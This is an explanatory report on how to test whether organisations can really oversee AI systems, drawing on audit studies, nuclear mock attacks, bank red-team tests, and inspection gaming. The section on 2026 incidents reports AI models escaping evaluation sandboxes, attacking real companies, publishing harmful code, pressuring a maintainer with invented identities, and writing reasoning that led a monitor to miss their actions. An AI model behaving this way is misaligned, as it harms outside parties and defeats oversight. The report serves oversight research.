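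*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) describes the method and compares the results with countries' written laws. In the first round, a single-question probe run around 2010 and 2011, the researchers sent 7,146 emails to almost 3,800 firms, asking each firm its price and which identity documents it would need. The firms thought they were dealing with a customer, so their answers were part of their normal work rather than a description of it for an inspector.

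About 60 per cent of the emails got no reply. Of the replies, 22 per cent required no identification and 48 per cent did not require proper identification, according to EGAP's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, a summary by a network of researchers who run field experiments.

Firms in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, complied least, even though many OECD members had founded the Financial Action Task Force, which sets the rules. A customer would have had to approach about 10 firms there to get one offer without identification, compared with 12 in developing countries and more than 25 in offshore centres, which richer countries had long accused of helping money launderers. AJPS's *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014), a summary of the journal article, also reports that firms in tax havens obeyed the rules significantly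 more often than those in OECD countries.

The United States had done much to spread the rules. Firms there replied to only 660 of 2,996 emails. Of those replies, 274 offered a company without asking for any identification, only 62 asked for it, and the rest were refusals.

A country's written laws were therefore a better guide to its firms' compliance than its reputation. Findley and colleagues scored laws on matters such as bank secrecy and customer checks. By 2010, many offshore centres had stricter laws than the countries that criticised them. The score accounted for 17 per cent of the variation in firms' compliance, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.41. Findley and colleagues call this "relatively strong", though it leaves most of the variation unexplained. The correlation is about as strong as the one between safety surveys and shutdowns at American nuclear plants. If the chart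 includes only the 22 places it names, chance alone could produce a correlation this large about one time in 17.

A regulator relying only on the written laws could have roughly guessed which countries' firms would comply, but would have been badly wrong about the United States, the most important exception.

The researchers ran a second round in 2020 and 2021, after many countries had tightened their laws. The share of emails that produced an offer without identification rose slightly, from 8.7 to 10 per cent, while the share that met with full compliance fell from 9.7 to 5.6 per cent. The second round used a different and larger pool of firms, so these changes don't prove that compliance got worse. But they suggest that stricter laws had not made a large difference.

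Some of the test's results were also ambiguous. A firm that ignored the email may have been suspicious or just busy, and a firm that mentioned no documents in its reply might still have asked for a passport before completing the sale.

Researchers could test AI oversight in much the same way. They could pose as rejected applicants, write to 1,000 employers that use AI to screen CVs, and ask who can review the decision. They would count how many employers named a person and how many of those people replied, then compare the results with the employers' published AI policies. Recruiters would spend some time on fictitious applicants, but the study would be cheap and wouldn't interfere with any live system.

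### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

American law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to test each nuclear plant's guards with a mock attack every three years. The attackers try to reach a set of equipment whose loss would probably damage the reactor core, and the guards try to stop them. Both sides use blanks and laser equipment.

The plant gets plenty of notice. According to an NRC background paper, inspectors spend a week at the site studying its defences and planning the attacks. They give the scenarios to the plant, which has two weeks to prepare the simulation and object to anything it thinks unrealistic. The inspectors then return for the simulated attack. The guards still have to carry out the defence instead of describing it, and the NRC reports that the exercises continue to expose weaknesses "not readily observable through security plans".

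The early results were poor. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) reports that the NRC had tested 57 plants by 1998, and that 27 of them had failed to stop the mock attackers even though their owners had strengthened security beforehand. Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for stricter nuclear security, but he accepts that plants have improved a great deal. He estimates that 5 to 10 per cent now fail each year. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* reports similar results for 2025. Of 33 exercises at power plants and one fuel facility, 30 were effective, one was marginal and two were ineffective. The NRC cancelled another three.

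Easier tests may explain part of this trend, but probably not all of it. After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC made plants prepare for a larger attacking force, though Lyman argues that it has since weakened other requirements. Plants also have to act on what they learn. Inspectors check that a plant has entered each deficiency in its repair programme, and an ineffective exercise counts against the plant in the NRC's assessment.

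The nuclear industry has repeatedly tried to take over the tests. It already supplies the mock attackers, supervised by NRC inspectors and military advisers. In 1998 it persuaded the NRC to end the programme, but the NRC restored it after dissenting staff went to the press. According to Lyman, the NRC's commissioners decided in April 2026 that by 2028 inspectors will only observe exercises that the plants run themselves. The airport results suggest that the pass rate will then rise whether or not security improves.

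An AI regulator could face the same pressure. A company's staff will usually know its systems better than an inspector does, which is a good reason to let them help write a scenario, but not to let them choose the final one or mark the result.

### Three months without telling the defenders

European banks undergo a much more secretive test. In 2018, the European Central Bank published TIBER-EU, a framework for simulated cyberattacks on financial firms, and let each country decide whether to adopt it. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required firms that regulators select to undergo such tests, normally at least every three years.

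The regulator's test managers and a small control team inside the bank know about the test. The staff who defend the bank's systems aren't told, so they have to treat anything odd as a real attack. The testers work on live systems, using scenarios based on intelligence about who might attack that bank. The control team can halt the test if it threatens real services. If the testers get stuck, it can also help them past an obstacle so that they can test the defences behind it.

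Afterwards, the testers and the defenders write separate reports and go through the attack together. They can compare when the testers entered a system with when, if ever, an alert reached a person and someone acted on it. The bank then sends its regulator a plan for fixing the weaknesses. The regulator confirms that the bank carried out the test properly, but there is no pass mark. Each bank's results are confidential, so outsiders can't check whether banks that detect the testers sooner also cope better with real attackers.

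The online retailer with the refund agent could use a similar control team to test its staff's predictions on the live system. Two managers could arrange a burst of invented claims one Friday night, with the payment company ready to cancel any refunds that went out, so the retailer would lose almost nothing in refunds. They would record when the alert arrived, whom the engineer rang and when the last payment left. If the alert took three hours instead of the predicted 15 minutes, the retailer would learn that its plan depended on a screen nobody was watching.

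### Planting errors among a reviewer's cases

To learn how well a reviewer works on an average day, an organisation can plant known errors among the reviewer's ordinary cases and count how many the reviewer catches. A surprise test on one Friday can't show this. The count would provide some of the direct evidence that Langer and colleagues want from experiments on overseers, without taking anyone away from work.

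For years, airports have tested screeners with software that adds a picture of a gun or an explosive to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. GAO explained in 2016 that the TSA uses these images to measure screeners and also to keep them attentive and practised at finding things they seldom see. Screeners who miss too many in a month have to retrain. The TSA may replace an image that nearly everyone finds, and it checks whether one that many screeners miss is unrealistically hard.

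The number of errors caught is misleading on its own, because a reviewer can catch every error by rejecting every case. The assessor also needs the false-alarm rate, the share of correct cases that the reviewer flags as errors. In an invented example, two reviewers at the complaint firm each see 1,000 cases, including 40 planted injury reports that the tool appears to have marked as low priority.

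| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught, out of 40 | 30 | 36 |
| Hit rate | 75% | 90% |
| Correct cases flagged, out of 960 | 48 | 480 |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 50% |
| Sensitivity index (d′) | 2.3 | 1.3 |

Psychologists combine the two rates in an index called d′:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. A reviewer who can't tell errors from correct cases has a d′ of 0. Reviewer B catches more errors but is much worse at telling them from correct cases.

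The difference matters even more in ordinary work, where errors are rarer. If the tool misroutes 5 complaints in every 1,000, reviewer A will flag about 54 of the 1,000, of which about 4 are errors. Reviewer B will flag about 500, of which 4 or 5 are errors. Whoever handles those 500 cases will probably soon stop reading them carefully.

Forty planted errors are enough to tell a good reviewer from a bad one, but not to compare reviewers of similar skill. Reviewer A's true hit rate could plausibly be from 59 to 87 per cent. With 400 planted errors, the range would narrow to about 71 to 79 per cent, but one person might need most of a year to review that many cases. The firm would do better to pool the results of several reviewers. It would also have to recheck a sample of the cases it assumed were correct, since some of reviewer A's false alarms may be real errors that nobody planted.

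The planted cases may also change how reviewers behave. In this example they make errors nine times as common, and someone who finds an error every day is likely to stay more alert than someone who finds one a month. That helps if the firm plants errors permanently, but if it plants them for only two weeks, the hit rate will probably overstate how well reviewers do the rest of the year.

Results also depend on how hard the planted errors are to find. About 80 local TSA teams built their own test bags from partly different materials, which could make the hidden item easier or harder to find. The complaint firm could avoid some of this variation by reusing mistakes its tool has made.

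A planting programme can also lapse without anyone noticing. The TSA switched off the false images for an extended period on some new X-ray machines because the software wasn't compatible. Some older machines couldn't send their results automatically. In 2013, nearly 14 per cent of airports reported no results, and the TSA had no process for checking which airports hadn't reported.

Even a perfect hit rate shows only that individual reviewers catch the planted faults. To test whether the organisation would notice a recurring fault, the complaint firm could plant the same one in 20 cases spread across five reviewers in one week. If all five correct their own cases but nobody reports a pattern, the firm wouldn't know if its tool had gone wrong.

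### Harm, consent and choosing where to look

A live test can cause the harm it is meant to prevent. Missing a planted complaint harms no customer, because the complaint isn't real. But in a hospital, a false scan could take a radiologist's attention away from a real patient, and a false report on a real patient could lead to the wrong treatment. Using old scans in a separate session would be safer, but the radiologist would have to be told that it is a test. Stopping a live system has similar risks, so an assessor should usually start by stopping a copy of it, or by choosing a quiet hour.

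Staff may also feel tricked. An employer can reduce this by telling them that tests will happen, without saying when, and by promising not to punish anyone for a single missed case. The firms in Global Shell Games had no such warning and never agreed to take part. Testing without consent seems acceptable when the test is an email that takes a few minutes to answer. It would not be acceptable for an outsider to break into a supplier's AI system without the supplier's permission, which would normally be a crime.

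Testers also tend to look where they expect to find weaknesses. The TSA office that oversees most of the covert tests told GAO that it looked for procedures with low detection rates when deciding what to test next. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but the failure rate will be higher than the rate for all procedures. The inspection unit chose airports at random because it wanted results that applied nationwide. An AI assessor should decide beforehand whether to look for the worst fault or estimate how often oversight fails, and shouldn't present the result of a search for the worst fault as an estimate of the overall failure rate.

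Tests are also of little use if nobody fixes the weaknesses they find. The TSA's inspection unit submitted nine weaknesses to a new agency-wide process for resolving them, and by September 2018 the agency had formally resolved none. For some, the agency had taken up to seven months to decide which office should start work.

The TSA, which runs airport checkpoints, failed a test in the inspector general's latest round. According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, the Department of Homeland Security restricted a key finding to 13 people, and the TSA's leaders were not among them. The final report came out in November 2025. The department's secretary later told Congress that the TSA had carried out all the recommendations, but in March 2026 the inspector general wrote that his office had received no evidence of this.

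## What did the AI incidents of 2026 show about controls on paper?

These methods are meant to forecast what an organisation will do when a system fails. In 2026, several AI developers could compare their plans with real failures. While they were testing how well their models could hack, the models broke into the systems of companies that had no part in the tests.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

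Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills before releasing them. Irregular, a security firm that builds such tests for AI developers, supplied the ones that went wrong. In these tests, the model had to break into an invented company and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the model in its instructions that it had no internet access, but the connection was open. Anthropic has found seven runs in which a model then attacked real systems, and groups them into four incidents. It is most concerned about the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed the code before the library's security system removed it less than an hour later.

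Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and nobody at Anthropic or Irregular noticed the attacks at the time. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company searched its records only after OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models had escaped from a test. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and suspended all its hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. It told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two affected organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either.

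That search covered 141,006 runs but missed a batch of others with internet access. The fourth incident happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August, while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate. A wider search of about 481 million records found no other cases as serious.

Anthropic was therefore poor at noticing problems but fairly good at the other parts of oversight. Once staff suspected a problem, they stopped the tests within a day and could reconstruct what each model had done, so the company would probably have passed a proof drill on any of these runs. But a drill examines one case, and an assessor choosing at random from the 141,006 runs would almost certainly have missed the six bad ones. Even a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4 per cent chance of including one.

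An auditor with a checklist could have ticked isolation, monitoring and behavioural audits at Anthropic, because each existed in some form. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had largely relied on one control, the configuration of the test environment. Staff monitored some high-risk tests live, but generally ran automated checks on a sample of records afterwards. Anthropic also audits each model's behaviour before release, but those audits gave no warning of anything as severe as the incidents.

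Irregular also had a control that failed. Its paper *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that staff normally check whether the name of an invented company belongs to a real business or website. In one test they missed a match, and models attacked the real organisation. An auditor who only asked whether the procedure existed would not have learned that it could fail.

Anthropic later ran its monitoring tools on the old records. One tool, which reviews runs after they finish, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated, and when staff removed that reasoning, the tool flagged about half of the actions. The tool was like an auditor who accepts a manager's explanation without checking the work. New live monitors caught the behaviour reliably,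 but Anthropic built them after the incidents, so the old records were an easy test.

### Google, Meta and the British government's testers

Google's incidents happened in May, also during tests by Irregular. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that Gemini entered three companies' systems and that Irregular told Google in late July. Google says the companies were notified, but it disclosed nothing publicly until The Wall Street Journal reported the story in September. Google also says that the model stopped each time it recognised a target as real, and that it did no damage. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, adds that Gemini reportedly retrieved no information. Outsiders can't easily check any of this, because Google hasn't named the companies or the version of Gemini.

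Meta confirmed on 5 August that its Muse Spark model had broken into another company's systems. In *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, Gold quotes a spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Meta promised a full retrospective, according to Fortune (2026).

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given them internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent used invented identities to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept harmful code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's general security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and staff ended every run within an hour. AISI had judged internet access an acceptable risk with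 earlier models, and admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

The table gives Meta's position in early August. "Unclear" marks gaps in the public accounts.

| | Main control | What failed | Who noticed, and when | Who stopped it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Environment without internet access; checks on a sample of records | Connection was open; little live monitoring | Anthropic, after about three months (about seven for the January incident) | One model broke off its own attack; no person intervened during the runs | Live monitors that can end a run; checks before each test; rules for outside testers |
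| Google | Environment without internet access | Connection was open | Irregular told Google about two months later | The model, according to Google | Testing procedures, without details |
| Meta | Environment without internet access | Connection was open | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| AISI | General security monitoring | No monitor built to watch tests live | AISI's security team, after three days | AISI staff, within an hour of the alert | Tighter internet controls; live monitoring; checks that tasks are solvable |

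Irregular has promised improvements, but an outsider would struggle to confirm them. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that the firm gave no total number of incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, also criticised the firm for giving no dates and naming no one responsible for the repairs. He pointed out that Irregular had given three explanations for missing the company name: human oversight, the website being little known, and the possibility of a website appearing after the test is written. Irregular plans to recheck names regularly, which would directly address only the last of these.

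### The question that looks obvious now

An assessor could have asked for a demonstration that a test machine couldn't reach the internet. This takes minutes, and it would have exposed the open connection in the tests that Irregular supplied to Anthropic. Asking staff whether the machine had internet access would have been much less useful. Anthropic says neither company knew about the connection, so staff at both would probably have answered "no" in good faith.

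But the request looks obvious partly because everyone now knows what went wrong, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who were told how the war ended judged that outcome more likely than people who weren't, even when he asked the first group to answer as if they hadn't been told.

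Anthropic's August post can be used to estimate roughly how many other sensible questions would have missed the fault. It lists six areas of security work, most of which the company did before it discovered the incidents. It also lists practices for outside testers, which the company wrote afterwards and which can be divided into seven checks. An assessor could have asked for proof of each of the 13 items.

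| Source of the request | Requests | Would expose the open connection | Would expose another weakness behind the incidents | Would expose neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security work, mostly done beforehand | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Practices for outside testers, written afterwards | 7 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The two successful requests are to verify the network settings before a test and to have the model try to break out under supervision. Four others would have exposed weaknesses such as unclear limits in the instructions or no live monitoring. The remaining seven, including all six based on the earlier security work, would have found nothing relevant. Those six were reasonable questions about serious dangers, such as model theft, but they concerned Anthropic's own systems, and the fault was in a supplier's.

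An assessor who picked one of the 13 requests at random would have had a 15 per cent chance of finding the open connection, and one who picked three would have had a 42 per cent chance. The real odds were probably worse, because the list was written afterwards and is skewed towards requests that would have worked. An assessor in early 2026 could have thought of dozens more, and would also have had to choose the right test environment.

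Asking an organisation to demonstrate that its environment was sealed would not have worked everywhere. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) contrasts the configuration errors at Anthropic and Meta with OpenAI's case, in which an agent reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw. Before anyone knew about the flaw, OpenAI could probably have given a convincing demonstration. At AISI, the request would have revealed only what the staff already knew.

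OpenAI also had trouble noticing when its models escaped. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that staff spotted one escape and cleaned up the affected system, but missed another escape two days later. They shut the models down only after the models had broken into another company's network.

A more general request would have been to make a test machine do something forbidden but harmless and see who noticed. For example, one manager could have had a machine contact an outside address set up for the purpose, without telling the people on duty. At Anthropic, where staff watched only some tests live, an assessor who chose the test at random could well have got no response. At AISI, an alert might have come too late. This request depends less on hindsight, because the assessor doesn't have to guess how a model will get out. The assessor still has to choose the test, since a company would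 naturally offer one it watches closely.

### Rite Aid's false matches

Most organisations will never test a model's hacking skills. They are more like Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain that used facial recognition in some stores between 2012 and 2020 to alert staff to suspected shoplifters. In a 2023 complaint, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that the system had produced thousands of false matches, and that staff acting on these alerts had followed customers around stores, searched them or accused them of theft.

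Rite Aid employees oversaw the system by deciding what to do about each alert. The FTC alleged that the company trained them badly, didn't test the system's accuracy before using it and didn't track how often it was wrong. A later version let employees report bad matches, and company policy required them to, but according to the FTC, Rite Aid didn't make sure they did. The company disputed the allegations and settled, accepting a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance, so no court ruled on the claims.

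An assessor could have found this weakness by asking how many bad matches each store had reported in the past month. If a store had hundreds of alerts and no reports, its staff almost certainly weren't reporting mistakes. An assessor could have thought to ask this without much hindsight, because any system that identifies people will sometimes be wrong.

Staff at AI developers use AI too, and can miss its mistakes. Bonifield (2026), in *Meta rogue ai agent security incident*, describes how a Meta engineer used an internal AI agent to analyse a colleague's technical question. The agent gave inaccurate advice, which led to Meta employees having unauthorised access to company and user data for almost two hours. A spokesperson said that no user data had been mishandled. The case may show that having a person between an AI's advice and its consequences isn't enough, but the evidence comes from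 press reports and Meta's statement, not an official inquiry.

### What companies now have to report

A large collection of incident reports could in principle show which assessments predict good oversight. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours to alert an authority if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report includes the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model.

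Most categories in the law's definition require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta caused no known injuries, so the companies probably didn't have to report them under this law. From 2027, the state will publish a yearly summary without company names, so outside researchers won't be able to compare a company's incidents with its audit results.

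The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for more useful information. Developers can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to report the chain of events behind a serious incident, its causes, any safeguards that failed and any related near misses. The deadline for a first report depends on the harm. For a serious cybersecurity breach, it is five days. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but the Act still requires it to report serious incidents.

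It isn't clear whether regulators heard about the 2026 incidents before the public did. The Record found that neither Irregular nor its customers had said publicly whether they had notified any regulator. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations.

Even with complete reports, it would be hard to tell whether audit scores predict incidents. If researchers compared the two at ten developers, chance alone could easily produce a correlation of up to about 0.63 in either direction. The strongest correlation between questionnaire answers and later problems at American nuclear plants was −0.48, which is within that range. SB 53 and the EU code also apply only to developers, so a company like Rite Aid would not have to report under either.

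Models from the three top-graded companies in the summer's AI Safety Index broke into real companies' systems. However, a count of incidents would favour any developer that had never looked for them. The time between the start of an incident and its discovery would be a better measure, but it can be measured only for incidents that someone has found. Anthropic's January incident would not have appeared in any database until August.

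Descriptions of the same event can also disagree. The OECD's public incident monitor, which uses AI-generated summaries, has conflicting entries on the Meta breach. According to *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (OECD, 2026), the breach caused no damage, but *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (OECD, 2026) classifies it as harm to property. Anthropic's view of its own incidents changed within six weeks. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behaviour, but by September it had concluded that the models had disregarded evidence that their targets were real and had acted recklessly.

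Near misses would provide more data. When Anthropic checked its recent internal tests, it found several configuration errors that models had used without compromising any outside system. But a company that looks harder will find more near misses too. Regulators could avoid that problem by requiring developers to stage harmless escapes and report how long staff took to notice. Ten developers staging one a month would produce 120 results a year, including the escapes that nobody noticed.

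## How can the methods be combined when organisations learn to pass them?

Every method of testing oversight becomes easier to pass once an organisation knows what the assessor will look for. If a developer has to stage one harmless escape a month, its staff will learn to expect it. If none has happened by the 25th, they will probably watch the tests more closely than they did at the start of the month. Hospitals provide some of the best evidence of how behaviour changes.

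### Inspection week

The Joint Commission doesn't tell American hospitals when its surveyors will arrive, but a visit lasts about a week and everyone soon knows about it. A hospital that loses its accreditation may have to close, so many hospitals now train their staff in "survey readiness", according to AcademyHealth.

*Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted during these visits with patients admitted in the weeks before and after. Of patients admitted during the visits, 7.03 per cent died within 30 days, against 7.21 per cent at other times, according to Healthcare Dive. That is about one death fewer for every 550 patients. In major teaching hospitals, the rate fell from 6.41 to 5.93 per cent. After adjustment, the fall was 0.38 percentage points, with a plausible range of 0.03 to 0.74.

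Hospitals couldn't choose the week, and the number of admissions didn't change significantly, so they probably didn't get this result by turning sick patients away. The improvement also doesn't seem to come from what inspectors focus on, such as infections. According to Miller, in *Under Scrutiny*, the researchers think that doctors and nurses may have been more vigilant, but they didn't measure vigilance directly.

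An assessor who arrives without warning may therefore see a slightly better organisation than customers normally deal with. In hospitals the difference was too small to make a bad hospital look good. It could be much larger for AI oversight, because a reviewer who normally approves cases without reading them can easily read every one while the assessor is present.

### Meeting the target

Some health service managers in England were clearly trying to mislead inspectors, whereas the people in the American study may not have been. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes how the government began publishing star ratings for health service organisations in 2001, based on about 50 kinds of targets. Managers whose organisations did badly were more likely to lose their jobs.

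Ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Inspectors found evidence that a third of the services had "corrected" their response times to bring them under the limit. Emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours. Doctors reported that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring performance. Some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of meeting the target. According to official figures for 2004–05, emergency departments dealt with 96 per cent of patients within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients surveyed reported this.

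One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

But the targets also achieved something. By March 2003, almost no patients in England were waiting more than a year for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10 per cent in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland, none of which had star ratings. The LSE, where Bevan worked, quotes the writer Nicholas Timmins, who has "no doubt" that the system worked on waiting times. Bevan and Hood are more cautious, because nobody systematically audited the figures. In the studies they cite, between 7 and 33 per cent of organisations had manipulated the system. Most organisations may have been honest, but nobody could tell from the ratings which ones were.

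Bevan and Hood distinguish four situations that look the same when an organisation reports meeting its target. Suppose a bank uses AI to block suspicious payments, and reports that its engineers stopped the system within ten minutes in every practice. The bank may be good at oversight generally. Its engineers may instead spend so much time practising that nobody reads complaints from customers whose payments were blocked. They may stop the AI within ten minutes but leave thousands of wage payments stuck in a queue. Or someone may start the clock late, so that the reported times are shorter than the real ones.

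### How organisations prepare

An organisation can prepare for a checklist audit without changing its AI systems. The bank's compliance officer can check the published list and write any missing documents the week before the auditor arrives.

Staff can pass a single question by memorising a name. In the earlier invented figures, 90 per cent of organisations able to stop their system answered well, against 50 per cent of those unable to. If news of the question spread and 85 per cent of the second group learned a good answer, such an answer would raise the probability that an organisation can stop its system from 40 per cent to only 41.

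Before a tabletop exercise, the bank can rehearse a similar scenario with a hired consultant and agree on who will say what. This is easy if the assessor uses the same scenario at every bank. Staff can prepare for an unannounced test only if they are tipped off, perhaps by a colleague who helped arrange it or by a clue like the familiar bag at the American airport. The bank can prepare for a demonstration by keeping one case file in perfect order, or by putting its best engineer on duty whenever an assessor might come.

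Some preparation for tests is useful. An engineer who practises stopping the AI every week just to pass the test will still be able to stop it in an emergency. This is a strong argument for demonstration requests, because an organisation often can't fake the ability without acquiring it. But the ability may be narrow. If only one engineer practises, on only one system, the organisation may be unable to stop the AI when that engineer is on holiday.

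### Countermeasures and what they cost

Drawing the question, case or system at random makes selective preparation less useful. Suppose the bank has 20 AI systems and has prepared 15 of them. An assessor who draws one system at random has a 25 per cent chance of picking an unprepared one. Drawing three raises the chance of picking at least one to 60 per cent. Bevan and Hood compare this approach to speed cameras, where drivers may know the locations but not which cameras are switched on. However, a random draw can miss the most dangerous system, so the assessor may want to choose one system deliberately and draw the others. Random draws also make results from different banks harder to compare.

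Asking people separately, as in the five-person example at the complaint firm, stops them from copying the most senior person's answer. But the assessor has to reach them at about the same time, which may take several interviewers. Requiring people to act makes a memorised answer much less useful, but it takes longer and may disrupt the service.

Changing assessors makes it harder for staff to learn one person's habits, and makes an assessor less likely to become too friendly with staff. But a new assessor needs time to learn how the bank's systems work. Assessors also often disagree about the same organisation, so a change in the bank's results may reflect only the change of assessor.

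Bevan and Hood also recommend auditing the data behind the results and making random visits with more face-to-face questioning. At the bank, the assessor could take the time of a practice stop from the server instead of the engineer's report. Visits are useful partly because staff talk to inspectors. In research Bevan and Hood cite on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, inspectors rarely finished a visit without a useful tip from an employee. Bevan and Hood expect their measures to reduce manipulation but not end it, and they didn't test them.

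Employees are more likely to talk honestly if their organisation can't lose its licence over the result. An assessor can therefore separate low-stakes tests meant to find faults from high-stakes certification. The bank's board might commission surprise tests and keep the detailed results private, while its regulator checks only that the tests took place and that the bank fixed any serious faults. This would encourage the bank to choose hard tests. But the regulator could then certify the bank without knowing about a fault the board had discovered the week before. The board and the regulator would need to agree beforehand which faults the bank must report at once, such as being unable to stop a system that is harming customers.

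### Assessors who stay

A good reason to keep assessors permanently inside an organisation is that it can't make a special effort to impress them all year. A hospital, for example, can cancel operations for the week of an inspection, but not for much longer. Apollo Research, which tests AI models, also argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside testers used to see a model only shortly before its release, too late to catch problems that arose during development, and that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do the work.

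In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving staff from the evaluation organisation METR access much like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants outsiders to understand its systems as well as it does, but can't publish everything they would need. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set beforehand, such as customer data. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

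METR's first report from inside Anthropic was about how fast the company is improving its models, not whether it can stop them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, or roughly 1,000 hours. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check much less of the reasoning than METR could.

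METR has published a disagreement with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this review, a much broader category than those it described in October.

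OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out procedures for agreeing the scope of each assessment and settling disputes. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Two of the agreements are compared below with METR's arrangement at Anthropic and the US nuclear regulator's inspectors. The details come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

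| Assessor | Access | Length of stay | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly that of the company's own risk assessors | Ongoing | Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Agreed parts of training, evaluation and internal use | Four months | Apollo can explain the limits of its work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations | Six weeks | Findings for both the company and the public |
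| NRC resident inspectors at nuclear plants | Set by law | Permanent presence | The regulator publishes inspection reports |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that OpenAI hasn't kept the promise. The scope matters for testing oversight capacity because an assessor who spends six weeks reviewing tests of a model's behaviour may never find out who could switch off an internal agent on a Saturday night.

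Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The main difference in authority is that bank examiners and nuclear inspectors work for the government, and the company they inspect can't dismiss them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes, that METR has too few staff, and that some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies. METR acknowledges those ties. The objection about authority is the most serious, because better staffing or stricter rules on social ties wouldn't fix it.

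Legal authority isn't enough either. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises American national banks, had examiners stationed at Wells Fargo while employees were opening many accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The agency's own review in 2017 found that examiners had known in 2010 about hundreds of internal complaints over sales practices, but that the agency had not acted effectively. Resident inspectors can also grow close to the people they inspect, which is one reason the NRC has traditionally limited how long they stay at one plant. Any extra vigilance may also fade once staff get used to being watched. The hospital study can't show whether this happens, because the surveyors left after a week.

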